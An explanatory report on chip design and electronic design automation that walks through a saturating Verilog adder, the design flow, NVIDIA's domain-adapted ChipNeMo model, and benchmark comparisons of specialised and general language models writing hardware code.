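# General language models and specialist tools in chip design

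## How is a chip designed, and which tools could a language model displace?

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors and the metal wires joining them. The largest chips hold billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so designers work mostly in text. They describe what the circuit should do in a language much like a programming language, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into the shapes that a factory prints on silicon. *Revolution or Hype?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper written for a panel of academic and industry specialists, puts the EDA industry at $15 billion and the chip market that depends on it at about $628 billion in 2024.

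For most of its history, EDA relied on hand-written algorithms. Around 2020, companies began adding machine-learning systems, each built for a single job, such as arranging blocks on the silicon. General models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, came later. They are language models trained for a wide range of tasks, including chip design. They can read a specification, write circuit code and run design software, so they now compete with some of the specialist systems.

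Whether general language models displace specialist tools matters for AI safety because some people propose using narrow AI instead of general AI, and chip design offers a test of whether that could work. Gains in chip design also contribute to AI progress. NVIDIA uses its current processors to train the AI systems that help design its next ones, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

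### From specification to code

A design starts as a specification, made up of documents, slides and notes that set out what the chip must do, how fast, and under what assumptions. Engineers write it with almost no help from EDA software. They then decide on the architecture, including what blocks the chip will have, how data will move between them and what will control that movement. At this stage, according to *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026), a team typically writes a model of the whole system in an ordinary programming language such as C++ or MATLAB. Engineers can run this model and later compare the circuit's behaviour with it.

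A small specification can show the rest of the process. Suppose a circuit must add two 8-bit numbers, each between 0 and 255, and give 255 whenever the true sum is larger. Engineers call this saturation. Plain 8-bit addition wraps round instead, so 200 + 100 gives 300 − 256 = 44. The University of Utah's *A Saturation Arithmetic Adder*, a file from a design course, lists brightening pixels and controlling audio volume among the uses for saturation. With wrap-round, brightening a pale pixel could turn it nearly black.

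Even this specification needed the words "between 0 and 255", because "add two 8-bit numbers and saturate" could correctly describe two different circuits. *Assignment 1*, an exercise from another course, asks for the signed version, in which eight bits cover −128 to 127. Without saturation, 127 + 1 would wrap to −128, so that circuit has to stop at 127 and −128 rather than at 255.

The engineer now writes the circuit at register-transfer level (RTL), a description of a circuit as registers and the logic that moves data between them on each clock cycle. The main languages for RTL are Verilog and its successor SystemVerilog. In Verilog the adder takes nine lines:

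```verilog
module sat_add (
    input  [7:0] a,
    input  [7:0] b,
    output [7:0] y
);
    wire [8:0] sum;
    assign sum = a + b;
    assign y = sum[8] ? 8'd255 : sum[7:0];
endmodule
```

The first line names the block, which Verilog calls a module, and opens the list of its connections. The next two lines declare the inputs `a` and `b`, each a bundle of eight one-bit wires numbered 7 down to 0. The fourth line declares the output `y` in the same way, and the bracket and semicolon close the list.

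Inside the module, `wire [8:0] sum` declares a bundle of nine wires, because the largest possible total, 255 + 255 = 510, needs nine bits. The line `assign sum = a + b;` attaches an adder to those wires. The adder is always present, so whenever `a` or `b` changes, `sum` changes a moment later, whereas in a program this line would be an instruction that runs once. The next line sets `y`. If the top wire, `sum[8]`, carries a 1, the total is over 255, and `y` receives 255 (`8'd255` means the decimal number 255 in eight bits). Otherwise `y` receives the lower eight wires of `sum`. The last line ends the module.

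For 200 + 100, `sum` holds the binary number 100101100. The leading 1 is worth 256 and the remaining eight bits are worth 44. Since the leading bit is 1, the output is 255.

This adder has no register, but in a working chip it would sit between registers, which are small stores that take in a new value at each tick of a clock. A line such as `always @(posedge clk) level <= y;` would store the result in a register. The adder's output must therefore settle between one tick and the next.

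The innocent-looking `a + b` is easier to get wrong than it seems, because its width depends on what stands around it. Desfrene, Corradi and colleagues, in *A mechanised, bidirectional type system for bit-width determination in SystemVerilog*, set out the language's rules for this in a form that a proof checker can verify. In an assignment, an addition takes on the width of the left-hand side if that is the wider, and so the nine-bit `sum` keeps the carry. In a comparison, both sides take the width of the wider side. Now consider an engineer who skips the extra wire and writes this:

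```verilog
assign y = (a + b > 8'd255) ? 8'd255 : a + b;
```

Both sides of the comparison are eight bits wide, so the total of 300 is cut to 44 before the comparison. Since no 8-bit number exceeds 255, the circuit never saturates. Removing the first `8'd` fixes the line, because Verilog gives a bare number at least 32 bits. Desfrene and colleagues found that even an established online tutorial states these rules wrongly.

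### Verification

The faulty line is legal Verilog, and it gives the right answer whenever the two inputs sum to 255 or less, which is the case for 32,896 of the 65,536 possible pairs. Finding the fault is the job of verification, which means showing that a design does what its specification says.

The engineer writes a testbench, which is code that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and checks its outputs. An EDA program called a simulator works out how the circuit would behave. The faulty adder passes a testbench that tries only 3 + 4 and 10 + 20, but fails one that tries 200 + 100 and expects 255. The simulator can try every pair of inputs for a circuit this small, but an adder for 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> pairs, too many for any computer, so engineers have to choose their tests well. They also write properties, which are statements that must always hold (for example, that the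 output is never smaller than either input), and use formal verification software to prove them for all inputs at once.

Software can also flag suspicious code without running a test. Altera's *ID:13284 Verilog HDL or VHDL arithmetic warning* appears when the result of an addition is too narrow to hold the carry, and its help page advises engineers to ignore it if the loss does not affect the design. That advice is sensible because some circuits, such as counters, are supposed to wrap round, and engineers can tell only from the specification whether a lost carry is a fault.

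The panel paper calls verification the most time-consuming and resource-intensive phase of the design cycle. It takes this much effort because a fault in the silicon may force a company to correct the design and manufacture the chip again, which engineers call a re-spin, whereas software can be corrected after release. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) puts the cost of a re-spin at millions of dollars and the delay at several months.

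### Synthesis and the three quantities

A synthesis program translates RTL into a network of logic gates, called a netlist. The engineer supplies the RTL, a target clock speed and a library of the gates that the chosen factory can make, and the program picks gates from the library and connects them. In a course at Cornell University, students use Synopsys Design Compiler for this step and pass the netlist to another commercial program, Cadence Innovus, for layout.

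The program has considerable freedom in the translation. The `+` in the adder doesn't specify how a carry should travel from the lowest bit to the highest. Passing the carry from each bit to the next takes few gates, but the top bit can't be settled until the carry has passed through all the others. Computing several carries at once is faster but takes more gates. The program can also choose how to select between 255 and the plain sum. Instead of building a switch, it can combine each of the eight lower bits with the final carry in an OR gate, which gives the same result.

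Designers judge such choices by power, performance and area (PPA), which they trade off against each other. Power is the electricity the circuit draws, performance is mostly how fast its clock can run, and area is the silicon it occupies, which largely determines what it costs to make. The tutorial for OpenROAD, an open-source program that turns RTL into a layout, compares synthesis settings on a circuit that computes greatest common divisors. The circuit occupied 4,295 square microns with the options set for speed and 4,074, about 5% less, with them set for area.

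PPA is hard to predict from the code. The Utah file includes a second way of writing the saturating adder and asks students to find out, by synthesising it, whether the hardware would be cheaper or more expensive. Professional engineers face much the same difficulty, because small changes in code can have large and uncertain effects on PPA, as Youngman and colleagues note.

### Layout, and the scripts that run it

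A netlist lists gates and connections but gives them no position. Physical design, or layout, supplies the geometry. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLayout*, divide it into five steps:

- Floorplanning divides the silicon into regions for the large blocks and fixes where the connections to the outside will sit.
- Power planning lays out the metal grid that brings current to every gate.
- Placement gives each gate and block a legal position, keeping wires short and avoiding crowds.
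- Clock tree synthesis builds the branching network that carries the clock to every register at nearly the same moment.
- Routing assigns all the remaining wires to the chip's layers of metal.

A poor floorplan makes good placement difficult, and a crowded placement may leave no room for wires, so engineers often have to go back a step or two. The software does the geometry throughout, while engineers choose the settings, read the reports and decide what to change.

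Engineers give most of these instructions as scripts in Tcl, an old and simple scripting language that nearly all EDA programs accept. The OpenROAD tutorial lays out Ibex, a small processor core, and uses commands like these:

```tcl
create_clock -name core_clock -period 17.4 [get_ports {clk_i}]
report_worst_slack
report_design_area
report_power
```

The first command defines a clock at the pin `clk_i` that ticks every 17.4 nanoseconds, or about 57 million times a second. The other three report results once the layout exists. Slack is the time a signal has to spare before the next tick. In the tutorial's run the worst slack was −0.99 nanoseconds, so the slowest signal arrived almost a nanosecond late and the core would need a period of about 18.4 nanoseconds. The design covered 191,262 square microns and drew about 32 milliwatts. An engineer could then accept a slower clock, change the layout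 settings, or rewrite the RTL around the slow path.

The whole run takes about eight minutes on an eight-core machine without human help, so automatic layout does not depend on language models. OpenROAD's developers count more than 600 tape-outs (designs sent to a factory) that used it, in older, less demanding manufacturing processes. Advanced processes are harder, and their scripts are long and full of numbers that come from experience. In one exercise, Li and colleagues ask language models for the Tcl commands that multiply certain signal delays by 1.081 and certain clock delays by 0.952 or 1.048, to allow for slight differences between transistors on the same chip. Each run of the commercial tools can also take a long time, so industrial teams still rely heavily on engineers who can guess well what to try next.

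### Sign-off and tape-out

Before a design goes to the factory, it must pass sign-off, the final checks by trusted tools. One tool recomputes the timing of every path, this time including the electrical effects of the actual wires. Others check that the shapes in the layout obey the factory's manufacturing rules and that the layout still matches the netlist. Engineers work through any remaining violations, and someone takes responsibility for the release. The engineers then send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out, and the factory uses it to make the masks that print each layer.

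Leon Stok, who heads EDA at IBM, argued in *Revolution or Hype?* that a design with billions of transistors needs complete accuracy at sign-off, and that language models lack the precision for it.

### Where a language model can take part

Youngman and colleagues divide this process at synthesis. Up to that point, nearly everything is text: specifications, RTL, testbenches and constraints. Afterward, the design is geometry and physics, which language models handle badly because a layout does not reduce naturally to a sequence of words. The division is real but less strict than it sounds, because the Tcl scripts that run the later tools are text, and so are the timing and area reports those tools produce. A model that cannot place a gate can still write the command that starts the placement program, read that the design misses its timing target by 0.99 nanoseconds, and try another setting.

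An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. Its harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure. Youngman and colleagues use "agent" only for a system that repairs its output within a fixed sequence of steps. They call a system that chooses which tools to run an "orchestrator". Most writers call both agents.

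What an agent could displace depends on the kind of specialist system it meets. There are three, and the answer may differ for each.

A domain-adapted model is a general model trained further on chip-design data. The usual example is NVIDIA's ChipNeMo, which started from Meta's LLaMA 2 and was trained on NVIDIA's internal documents. The argument for such models is that public chip-design data is scarce. Youngman and colleagues put hardware code at less than 0.1% of public code, and companies keep their best designs private. A company could easily replace a domain-adapted model with a newer general model once the general model did better, because both take the same requests and return the same kind of answer.

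Narrow optimisers produce circuits and layouts rather than text. Each is a learning system built for one design task, such as placing blocks or shaping adders, and cannot do other work. NVIDIA's NVCell lays out the 2,500 to 3,000 small reusable cells that the company needs each time it moves to a new manufacturing process. One part proposes layouts, and another, trained by trial and reward, removes violations of the manufacturing rules one at a time. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has said that NVCell does overnight on one processor what used to take eight engineers about ten months. PrefixRL, also from NVIDIA, chooses how to build the adder that a `+` sign leaves unspecified. It searches for arrangements of carry logic that meet a timing target with little area and power, and Dally has said that its 64-bit adder takes 25% less area than the equivalent from standard design tools. Synopsys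 and Cadence sell broader optimisers, DSO.ai and Cerebrus respectively, that search for good settings across several steps of layout. To displace any of these, a general model would have to find better designs or settings, or write a search program that does. It could also use the optimiser as a tool instead of displacing it.

Some researchers hope to build large circuit models, a middle ground between general language models and specialist tools. These would learn directly from netlists and layouts and serve many design tasks. In the 2025 panel paper, Igor Markov of Synopsys judged that they were still far behind language models in maturity and use.

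Most of the work described above is done by EDA engines, which are conventional programs that compute a design step or a check, such as simulators and timing analysers. Xu, Li and Schlichtmann would leave simulation and synthesis to these programs and give language models the jobs that scripts do poorly, like interpreting a specification or deciding how to repair a fault. Markov goes further and argues that the limits of language models keep them from replacing the traditional algorithms in formal verification, synthesis and layout. He works for a company that sells those algorithms, and his remarks about models failing at basic arithmetic are now dated. His point about efficiency has held up better. Adding up the delays along millions of paths is a job for compact, exact code, and even a more capable language model would have no reason to do it without such code. But an agent that writes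 software well might be able to write a new timing analyser, as an engineer can. An EDA engine could therefore be replaced by a program that a general model wrote, even if no general model ever does the engine's work itself.

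## What did NVIDIA's ChipNeMo gain from training on chip data?

NVIDIA built ChipNeMo because general models trained on public text have not been trained on its private RTL, specifications and scripts. Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023), in *ChipNeMo*, tested the model with and without each step of its extra training, so their results show fairly well what the training added.

NVIDIA had practical reasons to build ChipNeMo. Its internal studies found that up to 60% of a typical chip designer's time goes on debugging and checklist work. Engineers can also lose time waiting for answers because the experts they need are often spread around the world. And the company did not want to send private design data to another company's model.

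### The recipe

NVIDIA started with LLaMA 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023 with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Meta published the parameter values, so NVIDIA could continue training the models on its own machines.

The first step changed how the model reads. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaMA 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens chosen for general text, so a common RTL keyword may take up several of them. The team built a second vocabulary from chip data, picked out the tokens that LLaMA 2 lacked and that seldom occur elsewhere, and added about 9,000. Inside the model each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a new token has to start with something sensible. The team used the average of the old pieces. If LLaMA 2 read `posedge` as `pos` and `edge`, for example,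 the new token would start at

embedding(`posedge`) = ½ × [embedding(`pos`) + embedding(`edge`)]

With the larger vocabulary, chip text took 1.6% to 3.3% fewer tokens, which saves a little computing but did not improve quality. On multiple-choice questions about chip design, the finished 13-billion-parameter model averaged 57.8% with the new tokens and 57.7% without them.

Continued pretraining was the main step. A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge body of text, and training changes its parameters to reduce the average of

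−log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

This quantity is small when the model gives a high probability to the actual next token. Continued pretraining repeats the same process on new text. The team started with 23.1 billion tokens from inside NVIDIA, about half of them design code. The rest included 4.5 billion tokens of documentation, 2.4 billion of bug reports and 2.3 billion of verification code. The team then used less of the design code and repeated much of the documentation, so that documentation made up 34% of the training data and design code 24.5%. It also added Wikipedia articles and public code from GitHub, 9.2% of the total, to preserve the model's general abilities. The final mix contained 24.1 billion tokens, and the model went through it once.

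NVIDIA's additional training of the 13-billion-parameter model took 4,940 GPU hours, or about 39 hours on the team's 128 A100 processors. That was 1.3% of the 368,640 GPU hours Meta had used to train the original model.

LoRA, which takes even less compute, helped only a little. It freezes the model and trains a small set of extra parameters alongside it. The plain 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 averaged 47.1% on the chip questions. LoRA raised that to 49.6%, while training every parameter raised it to 57.7%. The team suspects that so much new information needs many parameters to hold it. Raising the learning rate, which makes larger changes to the model at each step, did harm. With the 7-billion-parameter model, a rate sixty times higher cut the chip score from 49.8% to 25.5% and erased much of the model's general knowledge.

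After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is poor at answering requests. The team therefore trained it on 128,000 general examples of instructions with good answers and 1,152 examples written by NVIDIA's own experts. Of the experts' examples, 480 were about scripts, 392 about bugs and 280 about the designs. A single pass was enough, and when the team repeated the experts' examples, the model started giving irrelevant answers copied from them. The order of the steps also mattered, because continued pretraining on a LLaMA 2 that could already chat damaged it so badly that the team called the result useless.

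The last part of ChipNeMo was a separate search system. In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval, a program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. NVIDIA adapted a small public search model with 3,000 automatically generated examples. To make each example, software picked a random passage, had a language model write a question that the passage answers, and collected similar passages that don't answer it. The adapted search model did twice as well as the original at finding the right passage, and 30% better than a stronger public alternative.

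### Three jobs, and how the models did

Liu and colleagues tested ChipNeMo on three kinds of work. As a chatbot, it answered 88 questions designers had written about specifications, testbenches and the software that builds a design. The search system could search about 1,800 documents, and human evaluators scored the answers out of 10.

The script-writing test covered two tools, a private NVIDIA Python library for editing and analysing designs and a commercial timing analyser that takes commands in Tcl. It had 180 short Python tasks, which a program marked against a reference answer, and 20 hard tasks from real work, ten for each tool, which engineers marked from 0% to 100%. The models could not choose the right functions for the hard tasks unaided, so the team added hand-picked documentation to the prompt.

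The team set aside 40 bug reports with long histories. Each model wrote a technical summary and a managerial summary of each report, then recommended who should handle the bug. People rated the results on a seven-point scale.

The scores below come from the first version of the paper, published in 2023. The two LLaMA 2 columns are for general chat models that NVIDIA had not trained on chip data.

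| Test | LLaMA 2 13B | ChipNeMo 13B | LLaMA 2 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, no retrieval (out of 10) | 2.33 | 5.21 | 2.35 |
| Chatbot, with retrieval (out of 10) | 6.46 | 7.40 | 7.40 |
| Python scripts, easy | 7% | 44% | 3% |
| Python scripts, medium | 4% | 39% | 4% |
| Python scripts, hard, with documentation | 15% | 41% | 49% |
| Tcl scripts, hard, with documentation | 6% | 36% | 18% |
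| Technical bug summary (out of 7) | 3.79 | 4.61 | 4.92 |
| Managerial bug summary (out of 7) | 3.15 | 4.24 | 4.58 |
| Choice of person for the bug (out of 7) | 3.00 | 3.61 | 3.91 |

ChipNeMo beat the LLaMA 2 model of the same size in every comparison. Against a general model five times larger, it won clearly on the chatbot without retrieval, the short scripts and Tcl. It tied on the chatbot with retrieval, and lost on the hard Python scripts and all three bug tasks.

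Small differences in this table deserve little weight because, with ten hard tasks per tool, the gap between 49% and 41% is less than one task. Some of the NVIDIA staff who graded the chatbot had also written its training examples and test questions. The scores were also still low in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues mention more than 50% correctness on scripts in their introduction, but ChipNeMo's scores in their table range from 36% to 44%, and they acknowledge a considerable gap to human experts.

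### Private knowledge, rare languages or better reasoning?

The chatbot results are the most informative because the team scored each model with and without retrieval. Without retrieval, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 did no better than the 13-billion-parameter version, because extra size didn't help with facts that were in neither model's training data. ChipNeMo had been trained on those facts and scored more than twice as high.

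Retrieval removed most of ChipNeMo's lead when it found the right passage, which the averages imply it did for about seven questions in ten. On those questions, ChipNeMo scored 4.66 without the passage, against 2.13 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. With the passage, the scores were 7.86 and 7.68. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 8.38 with the passage, so the stronger general model used it better than ChipNeMo did. ChipNeMo kept a large lead only when the search missed the right passage, scoring 6.36 against 3.72 for the smaller LLaMA 2 and 5.20 for the larger one. This is what one would expect if training had mainly taught ChipNeMo facts about NVIDIA's designs.

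The multiple-choice results fit this reading. On 94 questions about NVIDIA's own designs, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 43.6% to 67.9%. On 227 questions about circuit design in general, it rose only from 55.5% to 56.8%, though Liu and colleagues report significant improvement in both areas. If the training had made LLaMA 2 better at circuit design in general, the second score should have risen much more. Scores on four tests of common sense and reading each changed by a point or less, and the score on MMLU, a broad exam covering many school and university subjects, fell from 55.4% to 53.4%.

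Another part of the gain came from familiarity with rare languages. Every model was given documentation for the hard scripts. The large LLaMA 2 did well in Python, which is very common on the internet, but badly in Tcl, probably because it had seen little of it. ChipNeMo scored twice as high in Tcl. The pattern was similar for Verilog. On the problems with human-written descriptions in VerilogEval, a public set of small Verilog problems, ChipNeMo's pass rate was 22.4%, compared with 9.0% for the plain 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. On a comparable set of Python problems, the pass rate rose only from 17.1% to 17.7%. Verilog scores fell noticeably when the team left public data out of the training mixture, so some of the Verilog gain came from public GitHub code, which any developer of a general model can also collect.

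The experts' 1,152 examples, by contrast, mostly taught the model what users want. They raised the score on easy Python scripts from 26% to 44% and on managerial summaries from 3.45 to 4.24, but left the score on technical summaries unchanged at 4.61. Liu and colleagues suggest that the script examples taught the model to present code in a form engineers could run directly. They also think managerial summaries depend on keeping the names of the people involved, which general training does not emphasise.

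So most of the gain seems to come from private knowledge, with a smaller part from languages and house style, and there is little sign of better reasoning. Whether such training is worthwhile then depends on how much of that knowledge a general model could look up. Liu and colleagues argue that retrieval works well when one passage contains the answer, but engineers often ask questions whose answers need context from elsewhere, and a model trained on the documents can supply some of it.

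That argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. LLaMA 2 could process only 4,096 tokens at a time, so the team had to cut long bug reports into pieces, summarise each piece, and then summarise the summaries. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model NVIDIA released in 2026, can process a million tokens at once. That is still a tiny fraction of the 23 billion tokens in NVIDIA's collection, so a search system would still have to choose what to include, but it could be much less selective.

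### ChipNeMo-70B against GPT-4

The first version of the paper was mainly an argument about cost. It covered only the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, and its main result was that a small adapted model could do about as well as a general model five times its size. A small model is much cheaper to run, and ChipNeMo-13B fitted on a single A100 processor, unlike the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. The savings would cover the cost of the up-front training if enough engineers used the model.

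In the same experiments, the larger model gained more from the chip data, which was a reason to try an even larger one. On the questions about NVIDIA's designs, the 13-billion-parameter model gained 24 points and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 16. Liu and colleagues listed a larger base model among the ways to get closer to human experts. In the paper's last version, in 2024, they added ChipNeMo-70B and compared it with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

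ChipNeMo-70B beat GPT-4 on the chatbot questions and on script generation, but not on bug summaries. On the chatbot test, now scored on a seven-point scale, it got 5.12 without retrieval and 5.68 with it. Retrieval added only about half a point, as expected of a model that had already learned much of the material. Oddly, these results come from a variant trained without the experts' chip-design examples, so the other training steps were enough to beat GPT-4.

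The win on scripts is less impressive than it sounds because part of the test used NVIDIA's private library, which GPT-4 could not have learned from public text. The team also published no result for GPT-4 with retrieval on that task. The large LLaMA 2 scored 3% on easy Python scripts without documentation and 49% on much harder ones with it, so GPT-4 might have gained a lot from the same help. On writing Verilog, where public examples exist, GPT-4 stayed ahead of ChipNeMo-70B. In 2024, then, a domain-adapted model could beat the best general model on questions about its owner's private designs and tools, but the evidence for any wider advantage was weak.

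### What NVIDIA's engineers use now

NVIDIA still uses ChipNeMo. Dally spoke about it and a sister model called BugNeMo in March 2026 at GTC, the company's annual conference. According to PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on*, he said the training data includes the RTL of every GPU that NVIDIA has designed. He said one of the biggest gains is that junior designers can ask ChipNeMo how a part of the GPU works instead of interrupting a senior colleague. This is the chatbot task from 2023, the one where private knowledge matters most. Accounts of the talk contain no new scores, and it is unclear from them whether NVIDIA has moved ChipNeMo to a newer base model. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes only the 7-billion and 13-billion versions built on LLaMA 2.

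General models have meanwhile spread through the company. In October 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that all its software engineers and chip designers used Cursor, a code editor built around language models (Dataconomy). A month later, he told staff that he wanted AI to automate every task possible, and that they should keep using AI tools even where the tools fell short (Fortune, 2025).

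In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia now produces three times as much code as before AI*, Wei Luio, a vice president of engineering at NVIDIA, says the company had earlier AI coding tools, some built in-house, but development sped up significantly only after it adopted Cursor. More than 30,000 NVIDIA developers now use Cursor, and the company commits three times as much code as before. Luio was talking about software, the figures come from Cursor's own publicity, and the volume of code is a poor measure of its value. Still, NVIDIA chose an outside product for everyday programming even though it had good reason to favour its own models.

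OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, followed in 2026. More than 10,000 NVIDIA employees, from engineers to lawyers, had early access to it with GPT-5.5. NDTV's *30,000 Nvidia Engineers Get Coding Tool Access In Push For Internal AI* reports a rollout to about 30,000 engineers. NVIDIA reports that debugging that used to take days now takes hours, but NVIDIA supplies the hardware OpenAI runs on and gains from OpenAI's success.

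In 2023, one argument for training ChipNeMo was that it would keep private data away from outside models. That argument is weaker now, because by 2026 NVIDIA was letting an outside model work with real company data. Each employee's agent works on its own cloud machine and can read production systems but not change them, under a policy that no data may be retained. NVIDIA has not said whether the company data includes the RTL of unreleased chips.

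NVIDIA's clearest statement about chip design itself came in June 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was the first customer to use ChipStack, an agent from Cadence, to verify its own chip designs autonomously. In 2023, Liu and colleagues had planned to work on similar verification agents driven by models such as ChipNeMo. The announcement is evidence that NVIDIA bought an agent from outside. It does not show whether a general model has replaced a domain-adapted one, because NVIDIA did not name the model behind the agent.

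There seems to be no published comparison between ChipNeMo and any general model newer than GPT-4. Outsiders cannot easily run one because the model and its training documents are private. When NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3 Ultra inside its ACE-RTL coding agent in 2026, it compared the model with two other general models but not with ChipNeMo. ChipNeMo's win over GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against the general models NVIDIA's engineers can use now.

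ChipNeMo's approach has outlasted the model itself and is now being applied to far stronger general models. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) promoted Nemotron 3 Ultra to chip companies partly because they can train it further on private data and run it on their own machines. ChipAgents, a company that makes AI agents for chip design, is already adapting Nemotron models for debugging and formal verification.

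ChipNeMo's starting point, LLaMA 2, matters for any proposal to keep chip-design AI narrow. ChipNeMo's ability to read a question, follow an instruction or write a Python loop came almost entirely from LLaMA 2 and general chat examples. NVIDIA's training added facts, some Tcl and Verilog, and the company's own practices, and the team took care to preserve everything else. After the training, ChipNeMo-13B still scored within two points of LLaMA 2 on an exam that ranges far outside engineering. ChipNeMo's knowledge and uses were much more specialised than its abilities. NVIDIA could build a narrow optimiser such as PrefixRL without a language model, but it could not have built ChipNeMo until somebody had trained a general one.

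## Do specialised or general models write better hardware code?

General models now score higher than specialised ones on the public tests of Verilog writing, at least when each model gets a single attempt and no tools. The lead is recent on the hardest of these tests, where a model that NVIDIA trained on Verilog was still slightly ahead of the leading general models of 2025. Specialised models are usually much smaller, though, and some with 7 or 8 billion parameters score nearly as high as general models many times their size.

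ChipNeMo's results provide little evidence on whether specialised models write better hardware code, because its advantage came mostly from facts about NVIDIA's own designs. The public tests are fairer to general models, since each problem is meant to state everything a model needs to know.

### The three main tests

NVIDIA researchers built *VerilogEval* (2023) from HDLBits, a website of exercises for people learning Verilog. It has 156 problems, from simple logic to circuits that step through a series of states. A simulator runs the model's answer and a reference solution on the same inputs, and the answer passes if the outputs match.

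Many HDLBits exercises use diagrams and tables, which the language models of the time could not read. The VerilogEval team therefore had GPT-3.5 describe 143 of the problems in text (the "Machine" set) and described all 156 by hand (the "Human" set), according to *From English to ASIC* (2024). *Revisiting VerilogEval* (2024) describes the second version of the test, which added the task of writing RTL from a specification. Both versions leave out modules that contain other modules, although engineers build anything large that way. Iwata, Masuda and Ishihara report in *CPU-Eval* (2026) that the median reference solution is only 16 lines long.

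RTLLM, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, began with 30 designs and now has 50, each with its own testbench. Its descriptions are detailed: one specifies an 8-bit adder built from one-bit adders and lists the name and width of every input and output. The first version included a simplified processor of 518 lines, but the second has only small standalone modules, so it also doesn't test fitting a block into a larger design.

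*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, CVDP, when models were getting close to full marks on both earlier tests. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems from scratch, and the NVIDIA team kept 783 after quality checks. The problems fall into 13 categories, including writing, modifying and debugging RTL, writing testbenches, and answering questions about code. Hidden test programs check most of the answers by simulation. The team checked that each program passed the reference solution and failed the unfinished starting code. At launch, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of the code-generation problems.

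CVDP is still easier than a real project. The model receives only the files it needs, so it never has to search a large design for the relevant part, and the benchmark includes no tasks from later stages such as layout.

### What pass@k measures

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore collect several answers to each problem and estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes. If c of the n answers are correct, the estimate is

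pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a model gives 20 answers and 5 are correct. The chance that one answer picked at random is wrong is 15/20, so pass@1 is 25%. There are 15,504 ways to choose five answers, and 3,003 of them contain no correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 3,003/15,504, or about 81%.

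The same 20 answers can score 25% or 81% depending on k, and a score at one k can't generally be converted into a score at another. A model that always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest scores 25% at every k. A model that gets 5 of its 20 answers right on every problem also scores 25% at k = 1, but 81% at k = 5.

Comparing one model's pass@5 with another's pass@1 can hide a large gap. In *RTL-Interact*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a specialised model, CodeV-R1, and a general model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on CVDP. At pass@1, Claude led by 46.6% to 31.7%. CodeV-R1's pass@5 was 46.4%, so comparing that figure with Claude's pass@1 would make the two models look about equal.

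Pass@1 is also closer to what an engineer experiences. A high pass@10 helps only if someone can pick out a correct answer among the ten, which is why *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) treats pass@10 as an upper bound on what selection could achieve.

Even at the same k, teams can report very different scores for the same model. On VerilogEval's Machine set, *OpenRTLSet* (2026) reports a pass@1 of 11.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while *RTL-BenchMT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.9%. The model's ability can't explain a gap that large. Differences in the prompt, or in how the test software extracts code from the reply, are more likely causes.

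### The scores so far

The table below keeps to pass@1 without tools or agents, and its scores are comparable only within one test. "7B" means 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Model | Kind | Year | Pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerilogEval v1, Human | GPT-3.5 | General | 2022 | 32.7% |
| VerilogEval v1, Human | GPT-4o | General | 2024 | 67.3% |
| VerilogEval v1, Human | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 2025 | 80.1% |
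| VerilogEval v2, specification to RTL | GPT-4o | General | 2024 | 63% |
| VerilogEval v2, specification to RTL | CodeV-R1 7B | Specialised | 2025 | 53.3% |
| VerilogEval v2, specification to RTL | ChipSeek-R1 7B | Specialised | 2026 | 64.5% |
| VerilogEval v2, specification to RTL | SiliconMind-V1 8B | Specialised | 2026 | 69.2% |
| VerilogEval v2, specification to RTL | GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 2026 | 90.2% |
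| VerilogEval v2, specification to RTL | Claude Opus 5 | General | 2026 | 92.7% |
| CVDP, specification to RTL (78 problems) | RTLCoder 7B | Specialised | 2023 | 3.3% |
| CVDP, specification to RTL (78 problems) | CodeV 7B | Specialised | 2024 | 5.4% |
| CVDP, specification to RTL (78 problems) | ScaleRTL 32B | Specialised | 2025 | 29.0% |
| CVDP, specification to RTL (78 problems) | GPT-5 | General | 2025 | 42.3% |
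| CVDP, specification to RTL (78 problems) | Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 2025 | 49.5% |
| CVDP, specification to RTL (78 problems) | ACE-RTL-Generator 32B | Specialised | 2026 | 49.7% |
| CVDP, 302 RTL problems | CodeV-R1 7B | Specialised | 2025 | 31.7% |
| CVDP, 302 RTL problems | GPT-5.2 | General | 2025 | 41.5% |
| CVDP, 302 RTL problems | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 2025 | 46.6% |
| CVDP, 302 RTL problems | SiliconMind-V1 8B | Specialised | 2026 | 33.7% |
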